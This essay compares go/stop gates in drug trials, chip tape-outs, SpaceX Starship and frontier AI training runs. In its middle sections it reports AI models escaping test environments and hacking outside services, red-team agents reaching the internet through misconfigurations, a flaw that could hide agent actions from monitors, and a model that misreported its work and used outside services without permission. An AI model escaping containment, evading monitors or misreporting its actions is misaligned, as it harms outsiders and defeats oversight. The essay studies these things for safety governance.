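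Engineers knew what to recreate in these tests only because they had flight data, though critics could fairly say that SpaceX should have run the tests before flying. This case best supports SpaceX's argument for flight testing, because ground tests, like chip simulations, can miss conditions that engineers don't know to include.

Ground testing can also destroy a rocket. In June 2025 a ship exploded on a test stand while SpaceX was loading it with fuel. The company traced the explosion to a damaged nitrogen tank that its inspections had missed. The loss pushed Flight 10 back by about two months.

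### The cost of learning by flying

SpaceX has launched Starship about once every three months on average. The longest gaps were seven months after Flight 1 and just over seven months before version 3 first flew. Starship flew 11 times between Artemis I and Artemis II. The 15 flights used 15 ships and 13 boosters, because SpaceX reused two of the boosters it had caught.

Losing a booster delays a program less when the next one is already in production. After Flight 15, Musk wrote that SpaceX had better designs in production or on the test stand, so the loss would not change its schedule (quoted in full in Hot Air's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned*, 2026). The fix he described was small. SpaceX would make the engines more consistent and have the software shut most of them down about a second earlier to save fuel.

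Investigations can delay the next flight even when a rocket is ready. But Reuters' *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes* reports that the FAA allowed Flight 8 before closing its review of Flight 7, after SpaceX said it had taken 11 corrective actions. Flight 8 then failed at almost the same point. SpaceX blamed a different fault, though vibration was again the cause according to an unverified claim online.

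These failures also affected people outside SpaceX. Debris from Flight 7 damaged a vehicle in the Turks and Caicos Islands, and four Florida airports held flights after Flight 8 exploded. Nobody on the ground was hurt in either accident, but a company that ignores the damage and delays it causes others will launch too readily.

Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its ‘Exploding Starships’ Problem?* (2025) called the method "a very expensive game of Whac-A-Mole". It also described a deeper problem, which is that Starship has little room for heavier parts. SpaceX wants each stage's empty weight to be about 5% of its fueled weight, while 10% is more typical. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, who tracks launches, said that every added part reduces the payload. He said outsiders can't tell how much the fixes have reduced performance, but he saw no "showstoppers".

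Starship has since reached orbit and returned a ship to the tower, which resolves some of these doubts. But the two orbital flights each carried about 44 metric tons, against a goal of 100 to 150, and SpaceX has yet to reuse a ship or transfer fuel between two of them in orbit. NASA once expected the first transfer in early 2025, and SpaceX now plans it for early 2027. NASA needs the fuel transfer because it is paying SpaceX to develop a Starship that can land astronauts on the Moon.

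### When each method makes sense

Suppose a new rocket has ten hidden faults, and each would destroy one uncrewed rocket before engineers fixed it. A program of ground tests costs $250 million. Its value depends on how many faults it finds and on the price of the rocket:

| Price of one rocket | Ground tests find five faults | Ground tests find two faults |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Saves $250 million | Loses $50 million |
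| $2 billion | Saves $9.75 billion | Saves $3.75 billion |

Ground tests of a cheap rocket save money only if they find enough of its faults, but even poor ground tests are worth running on an expensive one. If those tests find only five of the ten faults, though, the other five would still cost $10 billion in lost rockets, so a program like SLS can't afford to leave many faults to be found in flight.

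The calculation leaves out time. SpaceX flew again 46 days after Flight 14, whereas NASA might have had to wait years for another SLS. A slow ground test is easier to justify when replacing the rocket would take even longer.

Crew safety also affects the choice between ground tests and test flights. NASA needed a real flight to see how Orion's heat shield would behave on a return from the Moon, so it flew Artemis I without a crew. Before astronauts board a Starship, SpaceX will need stronger evidence of safety than a record of quick repairs, which doesn't show that the next fault will be harmless.

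Test flights could replace further ground testing only while nobody was aboard, the next rocket was nearly ready, and engineers could work out why the last one had failed.

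## Training runs held for safety reasons at OpenAI in 2026

SpaceX could accept losing test rockets while nobody was aboard, although the debris still affected other people. An AI training run can also harm outsiders. In pretraining, a model only predicts text, but in reinforcement learning it often runs code and uses other software, so it can do damage long before its developer releases it.

In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, and in September a model in training gained limited access to the internet. These incidents, together with the growing hacking ability of its new models, led OpenAI to hold back its work several times:

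| What OpenAI held | When | Reason | How the hold ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | The July incident and early test results for a new model, Astra | Smaller runs continued under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The same | The run restarted under new requirements |
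| Training and internal use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | The September incident | Work resumed without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced in late September | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI dropped the release and plans more training |

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, describes how the company had already paused employees' access to a model built to work on long tasks. They had seen failures that the company's tests did not cover. OpenAI wrote new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

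### The August holds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, gave the company one reason to slow down. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns before. Astra played no part in the July incident, so OpenAI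 had two separate reasons for the holds.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause. It described the pause in the past tense, so outsiders probably learned of it only after it ended. The largest run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to study the models' behavior and check its safeguards.

Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In its two main posts on the August holds, OpenAI did not say who ordered them.

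Before work could resume, OpenAI required stronger barriers around any code a model writes, tighter separation from the internet, and continuous testing of both against simulated attacks. It assessed each piece of work separately, and as of August 18 many pieces involving Astra had still not resumed. Safety research moved to the new environments first.

OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. During the GPT-4.5 run, engineers could treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely. Under the new rule, if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A mistaken pause does little harm, because engineers can resume from a checkpoint.

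The rule still leaves time for harm. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so a model could keep acting for about an hour before anyone stops it. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI later built a control system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens the last step, but people may still take most of the hour to decide whether to give that order.

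Monitoring also requires ongoing compute, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored model activity uses. If half of a run's compute goes to generating the model's attempts at tasks, and OpenAI monitors all of them, the whole run uses about 10% more compute.

### Restarting the largest run

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. It doesn't give the results of the smaller runs or a threshold for restarting the large one, so readers can't judge how close the decision was.

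The smaller runs served as proxies for the large one, much as de-risking runs are used to predict a large run's loss. They could test whether the monitoring worked and the barriers held, but they were less useful for predicting how a more capable model would behave, since the large run was meant to produce abilities the smaller ones lacked.

The same post does report test results for Astra itself. OpenAI gave models very hard security tasks and placed decoy targets nearby to see whether they would attack the decoys instead of doing the work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The post doesn't give the number of tests. If OpenAI ran 50, a model that misbehaved 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

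These results also concern Astra, but the held run was for later versions. Success with one model is only partial evidence about the next, as with the redesigned versions of Starship, and GPT-6.1 Astra was soon an example of this.

### The September pause

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again on September 20, this time for 11 days. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some agents escaped and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured.

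OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It concluded that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet undetected, which leaves open the possibility of a difficult way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access.

The September incident began 23 days after the large run restarted, so the August requirements were not enough to prevent it. The second pause produced a simpler rule that is easier to test and easier for outsiders to understand, though not easier for them to confirm.

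Training resumed on October 1, but OpenAI did not announce this until October 23. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outsiders could confirm one part of OpenAI's account, because the makers of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, published a record of a flaw that OpenAI had found. Outsiders could confirm less about the internal repairs. The day before the announcement, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

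### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not part of the September pause, because of what researchers found in internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services even when that might be unsafe.

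This gate came late, after OpenAI had trained the model, as it did for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI lost less than the cost of a whole new model. It hopes to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning, which would save the pretraining compute.

Outsiders can't test a model that OpenAI hasn't released, so they depend on Jain's account. The account is fairly believable, because a company gains little by announcing that its newest model is less honest than the last. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, OpenAI might have shelved the model even without a safety rule, just as drug companies drop weak candidates for commercial reasons.

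### What a safety case has to cover

On September 28 OpenAI proposed a more formal gate. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

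A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not harm anyone outside the cluster during this run". The developer breaks it into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each, so a reviewer can challenge a particular step. A list of tests the model passed would not show whether they were the right tests.

OpenAI's guidelines cover three layers of protection:

| Layer | What the developer has to argue | Evidence and measures |
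|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The training doesn't reward harmful behavior or cheating | Checks of the training tasks by people and AI agents, and tests of whether the model knows it is being tested |
| Containment | The model can't get out of its environment | Several barriers, repeated attempts to break them, and records that nobody can alter |
| Monitoring | Someone will notice misbehavior and stop it | Detectors that miss few cases, deadlines for responding, and an automatic pause if nobody responds |

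The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, as one safeguard, the programs that score a model's work should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If they penalized a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing it down, and the monitors would lose their best warning.

The three layers give much less protection if one cause can defeat them all. For example, a model that hides its aims could pass the alignment tests and evade the monitors. Containment would then be the only layer left, and OpenAI's agents broke through it during the September pause.

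The approval process is stricter than the one OpenAI described in August. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, a colleague who did not write the safety case must prepare a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case. The head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause affected runs if someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

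All three veto holders work for the company that wants the run to go ahead, and schedule pressure weakened similar reviews at NASA. Thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold that power alone. He also wants a model's attempt at misbehavior to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

It may be impossible to make a rigorous safety case for a training run. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that the first steps of safety engineering, drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which people will use it, raise unsolved scientific problems when the system is an advanced AI. Training adds to the difficulty because the model changes as it learns. Evidence gathered at the start may no longer apply at the end, so a developer would have to repeat the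 tests on later checkpoints. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from there to release. These reviews are stage gates. The Safety Advisory Group may also review the decisions, with oversight from the board's safety committee, but OpenAI's wording doesn't require this further review.

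### Embedded evaluators

Laws have given outsiders little information about training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on complying with American and European AI rules, applies mainly to models the company has released.

In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they will examine:

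- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models while they train.

The evaluators can see materials such as checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. This access could let METR answer questions that nobody outside the company could answer in August, such as whether the monitors cover the whole run. Like the independent committee that monitors a drug trial, though, the evaluators leave the decision to continue to the company.

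Critics say the access falls short of the pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may state that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

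Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. HeadTopics' reprint of the story, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), includes OpenAI's reply that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

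### Whether the holds were real gates

The case for calling them real gates is that OpenAI twice stopped work on its most capable models and dropped a model that was nearly ready to sell. Its rules also included the Critical threshold before Astra reached it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

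Skeptics doubt that such choices will last. In Fortune (2025), a critic of an earlier revision of OpenAI's framework argued that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. The 2026 holds are evidence against the strongest version of that claim. But David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his view that the companies are not nearly careful enough and that people need to look at culture, not just specific rules and laws. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the July incident was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

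The problem with the holds is that OpenAI both chose the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Being able to reverse a hold is not itself a weakness, since holding a project until better evidence arrives is a normal choice at a gate. All the training holds ended within weeks with a decision to go ahead, and the only hold that OpenAI didn't reverse was on a release. The holds did stop dangerous work for a time, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI would keep a run stopped for a year if repairs took that long.

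Competition makes a long hold harder because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can count on the other to wait. Anthropic did report in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was independent of any safety incident.

OpenAI proposes shared capability limits that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. It would judge capability partly by perplexity, which, like loss, measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it measured this on its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check the figures.

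## Which practices and failure rates carry over to training runs

OpenAI borrowed the safety case from other industries, and its outside evaluators do part of the job of a drug trial's monitoring committee. A borrowed practice helps only if the condition that made it work in its original field also holds in an AI lab. The five questions asked of every project show how training runs resemble and differ from drug trials, chip tape-outs and spaceflight. The table has two rows for the question about the consequences of wrong decisions, one for wrongly going ahead and one for wrongly stopping.

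| Question | Drug trials | Chips | Crewed spaceflight | Frontier training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the next stage cost, relative to the test? | Phase III costs three to four times as much as Phase II | Tens of millions of dollars for a tape-out, against mostly staff time | Far more than a fueling rehearsal | Far more than one small run, but less than all the experiments together |
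| How well does the test predict? | Poorly: 28% of drugs that enter Phase II pass | Well for logic, poorly for yield | Well for known faults, poorly for conditions that only flight produces | Well for loss, poorly for usefulness |
| Can anyone read partial results? | Yes, at planned looks | No, until the chips arrive | Hardly, after launch | Loss at any time, most abilities only later |
| What does a wrong go cost? | Money, and patients' time on a useless drug | A respin and perhaps half a year | Possibly the crew's lives | Months of cluster time and, in reinforcement learning, possible harm to outsiders |
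| What does a wrong stop cost? | A good drug that nobody tests again | A late product | Usually a delay | Usually a delay, and ground lost to competitors |
| Who decides? | The sponsor, though the FDA can halt a trial | The company | NASA's review chair, after a poll | The laboratory |

A company can start a training run, like a tape-out, without an outsider's approval. It can also read partial results, as in a drug trial but not a tape-out. During reinforcement learning, a run also resembles an uncrewed test flight, because a failure can harm people who had no say in the decision. No one field's procedure fits training runs completely, so a laboratory has to judge each practice separately.

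| Practice | Condition that made it work | Does the condition hold for a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Phased spending | Results from one stage arrive before the company commits to the next | Yes for the run, less and less for the cluster |
| Better proxies | The proxy responds to a change as the real thing would | Mostly for loss, partly for abilities |
| Cheap test articles | A failure harms nobody, the next article is nearly ready, and engineers can find the cause | Yes in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning only if containment works |
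| Early termination | Early evidence separates good projects from bad, and the people judging it have no stake in continuing | Yes for technical faults, but the judges usually have a stake |
| Pre-set stopping rules | Later data will resemble the data so far | Mostly for loss, not for new abilities |
| Sign-off checks | Engineers know which faults to look for and can see them in advance | Yes for known instabilities, not for faults that appear only at full scale |
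| Readiness polls | The program has to prove its case, and people who don't answer for the schedule can refuse | Only in part |

### Spending in steps and testing on small models

Phased spending limits a loss only when evidence arrives in time. Suppose a company wants a cluster that costs 1,000 units. If it first buys clusters for 10 and then 100, and the second shows that further scaling brings no returns, it has lost 110 instead of 1,000. But Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Spending $300 billion on computing might require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years to build.

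As these times grow, a company has to order its next cluster before it knows what the current one can earn. Drug sponsors do something similar when they start Phase II before Phase I has ended, but they risk only about $21 million a drug. Epoch AI concedes that better benchmarks might reveal a model's economic value sooner, and that builders can sometimes work faster. xAI, for example, finished its Colossus data center in 122 days.

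The decision to launch a run is easier to phase, because a laboratory can test a design on small models up to the last day. A small model usually learns from the same data by the same rules as the large one, whereas a mouse has a different illness from the patient. A laboratory can also measure how well its small models predict, which Scannell and Bosley could not do for animal tests. It can train a rejected design at a larger size, which takes only compute. Two such checks at a tenth of full size would use a fifth of the compute of a full run, and over several years the laboratory could learn from them how many good designs its small tests reject.

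A failed test run also leaves the cluster intact, whereas SpaceX needed a new ship for each of its 15 Starship flights. That makes it easy to try again, provided engineers can work out what went wrong. Spaceflight's requirement that nobody be aboard is harder to carry over. A small pretraining run can't hurt anyone, but a small reinforcement learning run may involve a model that can already break into other companies' computers. If so, it needs the same containment as the large run, which adds to the cost of its compute.

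### Stopping a run partway

An AI laboratory loses much less by stopping a training run than a drug company does by stopping a trial, because it keeps the model from the last checkpoint and can use the chips for another job the same day. After Biogen stopped its aducanumab trials, it could not later get the data that the rest of the trials would have produced.

A test before launch is worth less if the laboratory can detect failure early and stop the run. In the first worked example, where one project in five succeeded, a fairly good test was worth up to 48% of the project's cost. If failure shows after a fifth of the run and the laboratory stops there, the same test is worth at most a fifth of that, or 9.6%. If failure shows only after post-training, the test is still worth up to 48%. Tests before launch are therefore worth most against faults that stay hidden until the end, such as poor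 coding ability in a model that predicts text well. A numerical breakdown in the first week wastes less money.

Because pausing a training run takes little time, a laboratory can also act on weaker warning signs. If a real fault would waste ten days before anyone noticed it, and a pause to look for it takes one day, pausing saves time on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above 10%. About half of the bad-looking signals in the GPT-4.5 run came from real faults. Trial statisticians set strict limits on interim looks because acting on one usually ends the trial. A laboratory needs such strict limits for abandoning a run, but not for pausing it.

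A rollback can't undo everything, however. A commenter on a forum copy of *The longest training run* cites OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI upgraded the same system through many changes, then trained a new one, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. Rerun needed only 20% of the old system's training to beat it 98% of the time. Starting again can take much less training than repairing a model that has been through many changes. But OpenAI needed the first run to arrive at the final setup.

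The hardest part of applying drug-trial practices to training runs is deciding what counts as a failure. A confirmatory drug trial has a main endpoint, which the drug meets or misses. A training run produces a model that is somewhat better or worse than planned, and even a disappointing model may be useful for generating training text. A laboratory should therefore compare the expected value of the finished model with the remaining cost, rather than estimate the chance of success as a futility rule does. Suppose a run has used half of its budget of 100, and its expected value has fallen from 150 to 70. Finishing costs another 50, for a net gain of 20, so the laboratory should finish unless another use of the cluster would gain more. A drug sponsor faces the same choice with its money, but a laboratory can switch its cluster to a better project at once.

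A pre-set stopping rule also needs a measure the laboratory can read during the run. Loss works because engineers can compare it with the forecast at every step. Abilities are harder to measure partway through pretraining, because the model hasn't learned to follow instructions. Later results may also not resemble earlier ones if a new ability appears late. Laboratories can still write rules for events they can observe, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm.

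Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's measures of November 2026 only partly meet that standard. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a new 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which the company won't use it for research on improving later models. The length is predictable, but as described, the end of the wait doesn't depend on any test result. Starliner's many delays showed that waiting alone doesn't resolve an engineering question. If Anthropic uses the two weeks to run specific tests, the wait could work as a gate.

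### Who signs off and who can refuse

A laboratory can change most of a training run's code at any time, so it can check that code less strictly than a chip maker checks a design before tape-out. The model's architecture and, in part, its data are harder to change once the run has started, like a chip's masks after tape-out. Sign-off checks suit those choices, but they catch only faults that somebody has thought of and that appear below full scale. Nobody had anticipated GPT-4.5's summation bug, and it did not appear below full scale.

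Readiness polls carry over less well, although OpenAI's safety-case process copies their form. The three people who can veto a run all work for OpenAI. NASA's safety officers are also employees, so employment alone doesn't make a veto worthless, but they report outside the program whose launch they judge. A commercial rocket also needs a license from the FAA.

Nobody outside a laboratory has to approve the start of a training run. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) summarizes the law that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. As described, the law would still let the company decide whether to start a run. Drug sponsors also decide for themselves whether to start Phase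 III, but the FDA can halt the trial.

### What waiting costs

A hold at a gate is cheap if nothing changes in the meantime. In AI, chips and training methods improve quickly, so waiting has a benefit as well as a cost. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a model of how long a run should last. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a steady rate g, a run that starts at time S and must finish by T gets an amount proportional to

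e^(gS) × (T − S)

If a run must end at time T, a later start time S gives it better tools but less time. If tools improve exponentially at rate g, the product of tool quality and run length is largest when the run's length, T − S, equals 1/g. A longer run achieves less than one that starts later with better tools.

With hardware gains alone, Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 a year, which limits a training run to about 3.6 years. Adding 0.541 for better algorithms shortens the limit to 1.2 years, and adding another 1.03 for growing budgets brings it to six and a half months. Growing budgets shorten the limit by less if a company can add new chips during the run, and a 2026 addition to the analysis puts it at 10.2 months in that case.

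A newer estimate from Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and hardware gives 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the limit 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Training times have been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027. That date could be off by two years either way, partly because Epoch AI had training times for only 38 frontier models.

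The model can also estimate the effect of a delay. A laboratory that postpones a run usually has its cluster already, so only its methods improve while it waits. With methods improving threefold a year, a six-week delay makes the same computing about 13% more effective. If the deadline doesn't move, a run planned for 8.6 months ends with about 5% less effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods), and a run planned for three months ends with about 39% less. If the deadline moves instead, the laboratory gets a slightly better model six weeks late.

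How much a six-week delay matters depends on competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the pause "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, but Amodei says they will make up only part of the lost time.

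Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Drug companies and chip makers race too, but a drug sponsor can't skip Phase III to win because the regulator holds every competitor to the same gate.

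The model may not describe how laboratories choose. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the model on past runs. The paper's two main objections are that new chips arrive only every year or two, so a short wait often brings no better hardware, and that a company can keep using its chips after the run ends. The average run in the data used chips about two and a half years old, which roughly halved its compute per dollar. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that researchers don't generally plan their runs the way the model describes.

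The longest run in the data lasted six months, so the data did not contradict most of the model's upper limits. This is weaker evidence about frontier laboratories, because the test counted any run above 10^20 operations as large, and the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 took about ten thousand times that. The limits are best read as ceilings on run length, and the estimates of what a delay costs as rough.

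### Why 6.7%, 5% and one in two can't serve as prior odds

Published success rates of 6.7% for drugs, 5% for chips and 50% for new rockets are not a safe guide to a training run's chance of success. The assumed rate greatly affects how much a test is worth. A test that lets through 30% of failures and wrongly stops 10% of successes is worth up to 57% of a run's cost if 5% of runs succeed, up to 30% if half succeed, and up to 6% if 90% succeed.

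But each figure counts something different:

| Figure | What counts as one case | What counts as success | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | One drug for one disease, entering Phase I | A regulator approves it | The project usually ends, sometimes for commercial reasons |
| 5% | One chip project in a survey | The first manufacturing pass is good enough for production | The company usually corrects the chip and sells it |
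| One in two | The first flight of a new rocket | The flight succeeds | The company often repairs the design and flies again |
| A training run | A run, a model or a whole project | No agreed definition | Outsiders often never hear of it |

The two 5% figures in this comparison measure different things, because the one for animal research is the share of treatments that later reached approval. A chip that misses first-silicon success may still earn billions, as Blackwell did after its mask change, while a drug that misses approval usually earns nothing.

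GPT-4.5 could count as a success or a failure under these definitions. It met its loss forecast, and OpenAI released it. But it failed by the chip makers' standard because engineers had to fix faults during the run, and its commercial results were also weak. Suppose a laboratory launches ten runs. Nine reach the forecast loss, seven lead to a released model, four earn back their cost, and one finishes without any change to its code. The success rate is 90%, 70%, 40% or 10%, depending on which of these outcomes counts as success. If the laboratory also abandoned five other runs and never mentioned them, including them lowers the 90% to 60%.

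Sevilla and colleagues note that bugs force developers to discard half-finished runs, and that Meta's log for its language model OPT describes failures that kept the model from training for more than a day or two at a time. These accounts show that runs fail, but not how often, because laboratories don't publish how many runs they start.

A laboratory's private records would help only a little, because it makes few flagship runs. If it had completed five without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence. The runs also differ in scale. In episode 37 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI, discussed its estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and he couldn't name another part of the economy where inputs grow that fast. At that rate, a run today uses 16 to 25 times as much compute as one from two years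 ago, so the older run is a questionable guide to the next one.

NASA has the same trouble with its Moon rocket. The Space Review quotes Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, as saying that launching it every three years is "not a path to success". He canceled planned upgrades partly for this reason. Laboratories, however, deliberately change their methods between flagship runs to improve their models.

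Base rates can mislead even within their own field. Scientific American reported that John Honeycutt had admitted Artemis II's chance of going exactly to plan was only slightly better than a coin toss. He later clarified that the figure described new rockets in general, not this flight (KWBU, 2026).

SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II’s Launch Around The Moon* (2026) reports that NASA had estimates for individual components. NASA didn't have enough flights to estimate the risk of the whole vehicle. An AI laboratory is in a similar position. It can measure how often its machines break, how far past loss forecasts missed and how many design changes failed when scaled up. These rates come from its own runs, so they don't depend on an analogy. Multiplying them to get odds for the whole run would still be risky, because a single cause, such as new hardware, can affect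 several at once.

### The dispute over analogies

Some philosophers defend the comparison with medicine without using it to predict anything. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) starts from a 2019 argument by the philosopher Alex London. Doctors often rely on drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, trusting them because they have been tested in trials. Machine learning has the same gaps in understanding, so developers might manage them in similar ways.

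Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish two uses of an analogy. A predictive analogy is used to infer a hidden property from shared ones, as when the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that Mars might well have inhabitants because it is like the Earth. A generative analogy suggests a research strategy. In the 1950s the physicist George Gamow treated the link between DNA and proteins as a problem of translating between two alphabets, and biologists then tested possible codes. Ratti and Zuchowski consider the comparison with clinical trials generative, so developers still have to find out whether the strategy it suggests works for them.

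The paper borrows from medicine the strategy of mapping the conditions under which something works. Drug researchers learn at what dose, at what time and in which patients a drug helps, and where it stops helping. The paper proposes a similar record for a machine learning system, covering its data, users, hardware and the evidence for each intended use. It is about judging finished systems, mostly in medicine, rather than deciding when to pay for a training run, but the idea fits small experiments well. A record showing that HybridNorm had helped at 1.2 billion parameters and was untested above that would have been a fair warning, since it collapsed at 3 billion.

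Ratti and Zuchowski also observe that failed analogies leave few traces, because scientists drop them without writing them up. Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms were vortices is remembered mainly because he was famous. Well-known cases of successful borrowing therefore make it look more reliable than it is, much as readers can learn little about a laboratory's abandoned runs from the models it releases.

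*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, argues that drug companies spend 50–90% of their development costs on safety and quality, while AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage. The physician wants AI companies to spend at least one dollar on safety testing for every ten they spend on training. The gap is probably real, but the two percentages don't measure the same thing. The drug figure includes failed candidates and trials that test whether a drug works. If an AI company counted its experiments the same way, its percentage would be far higher, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

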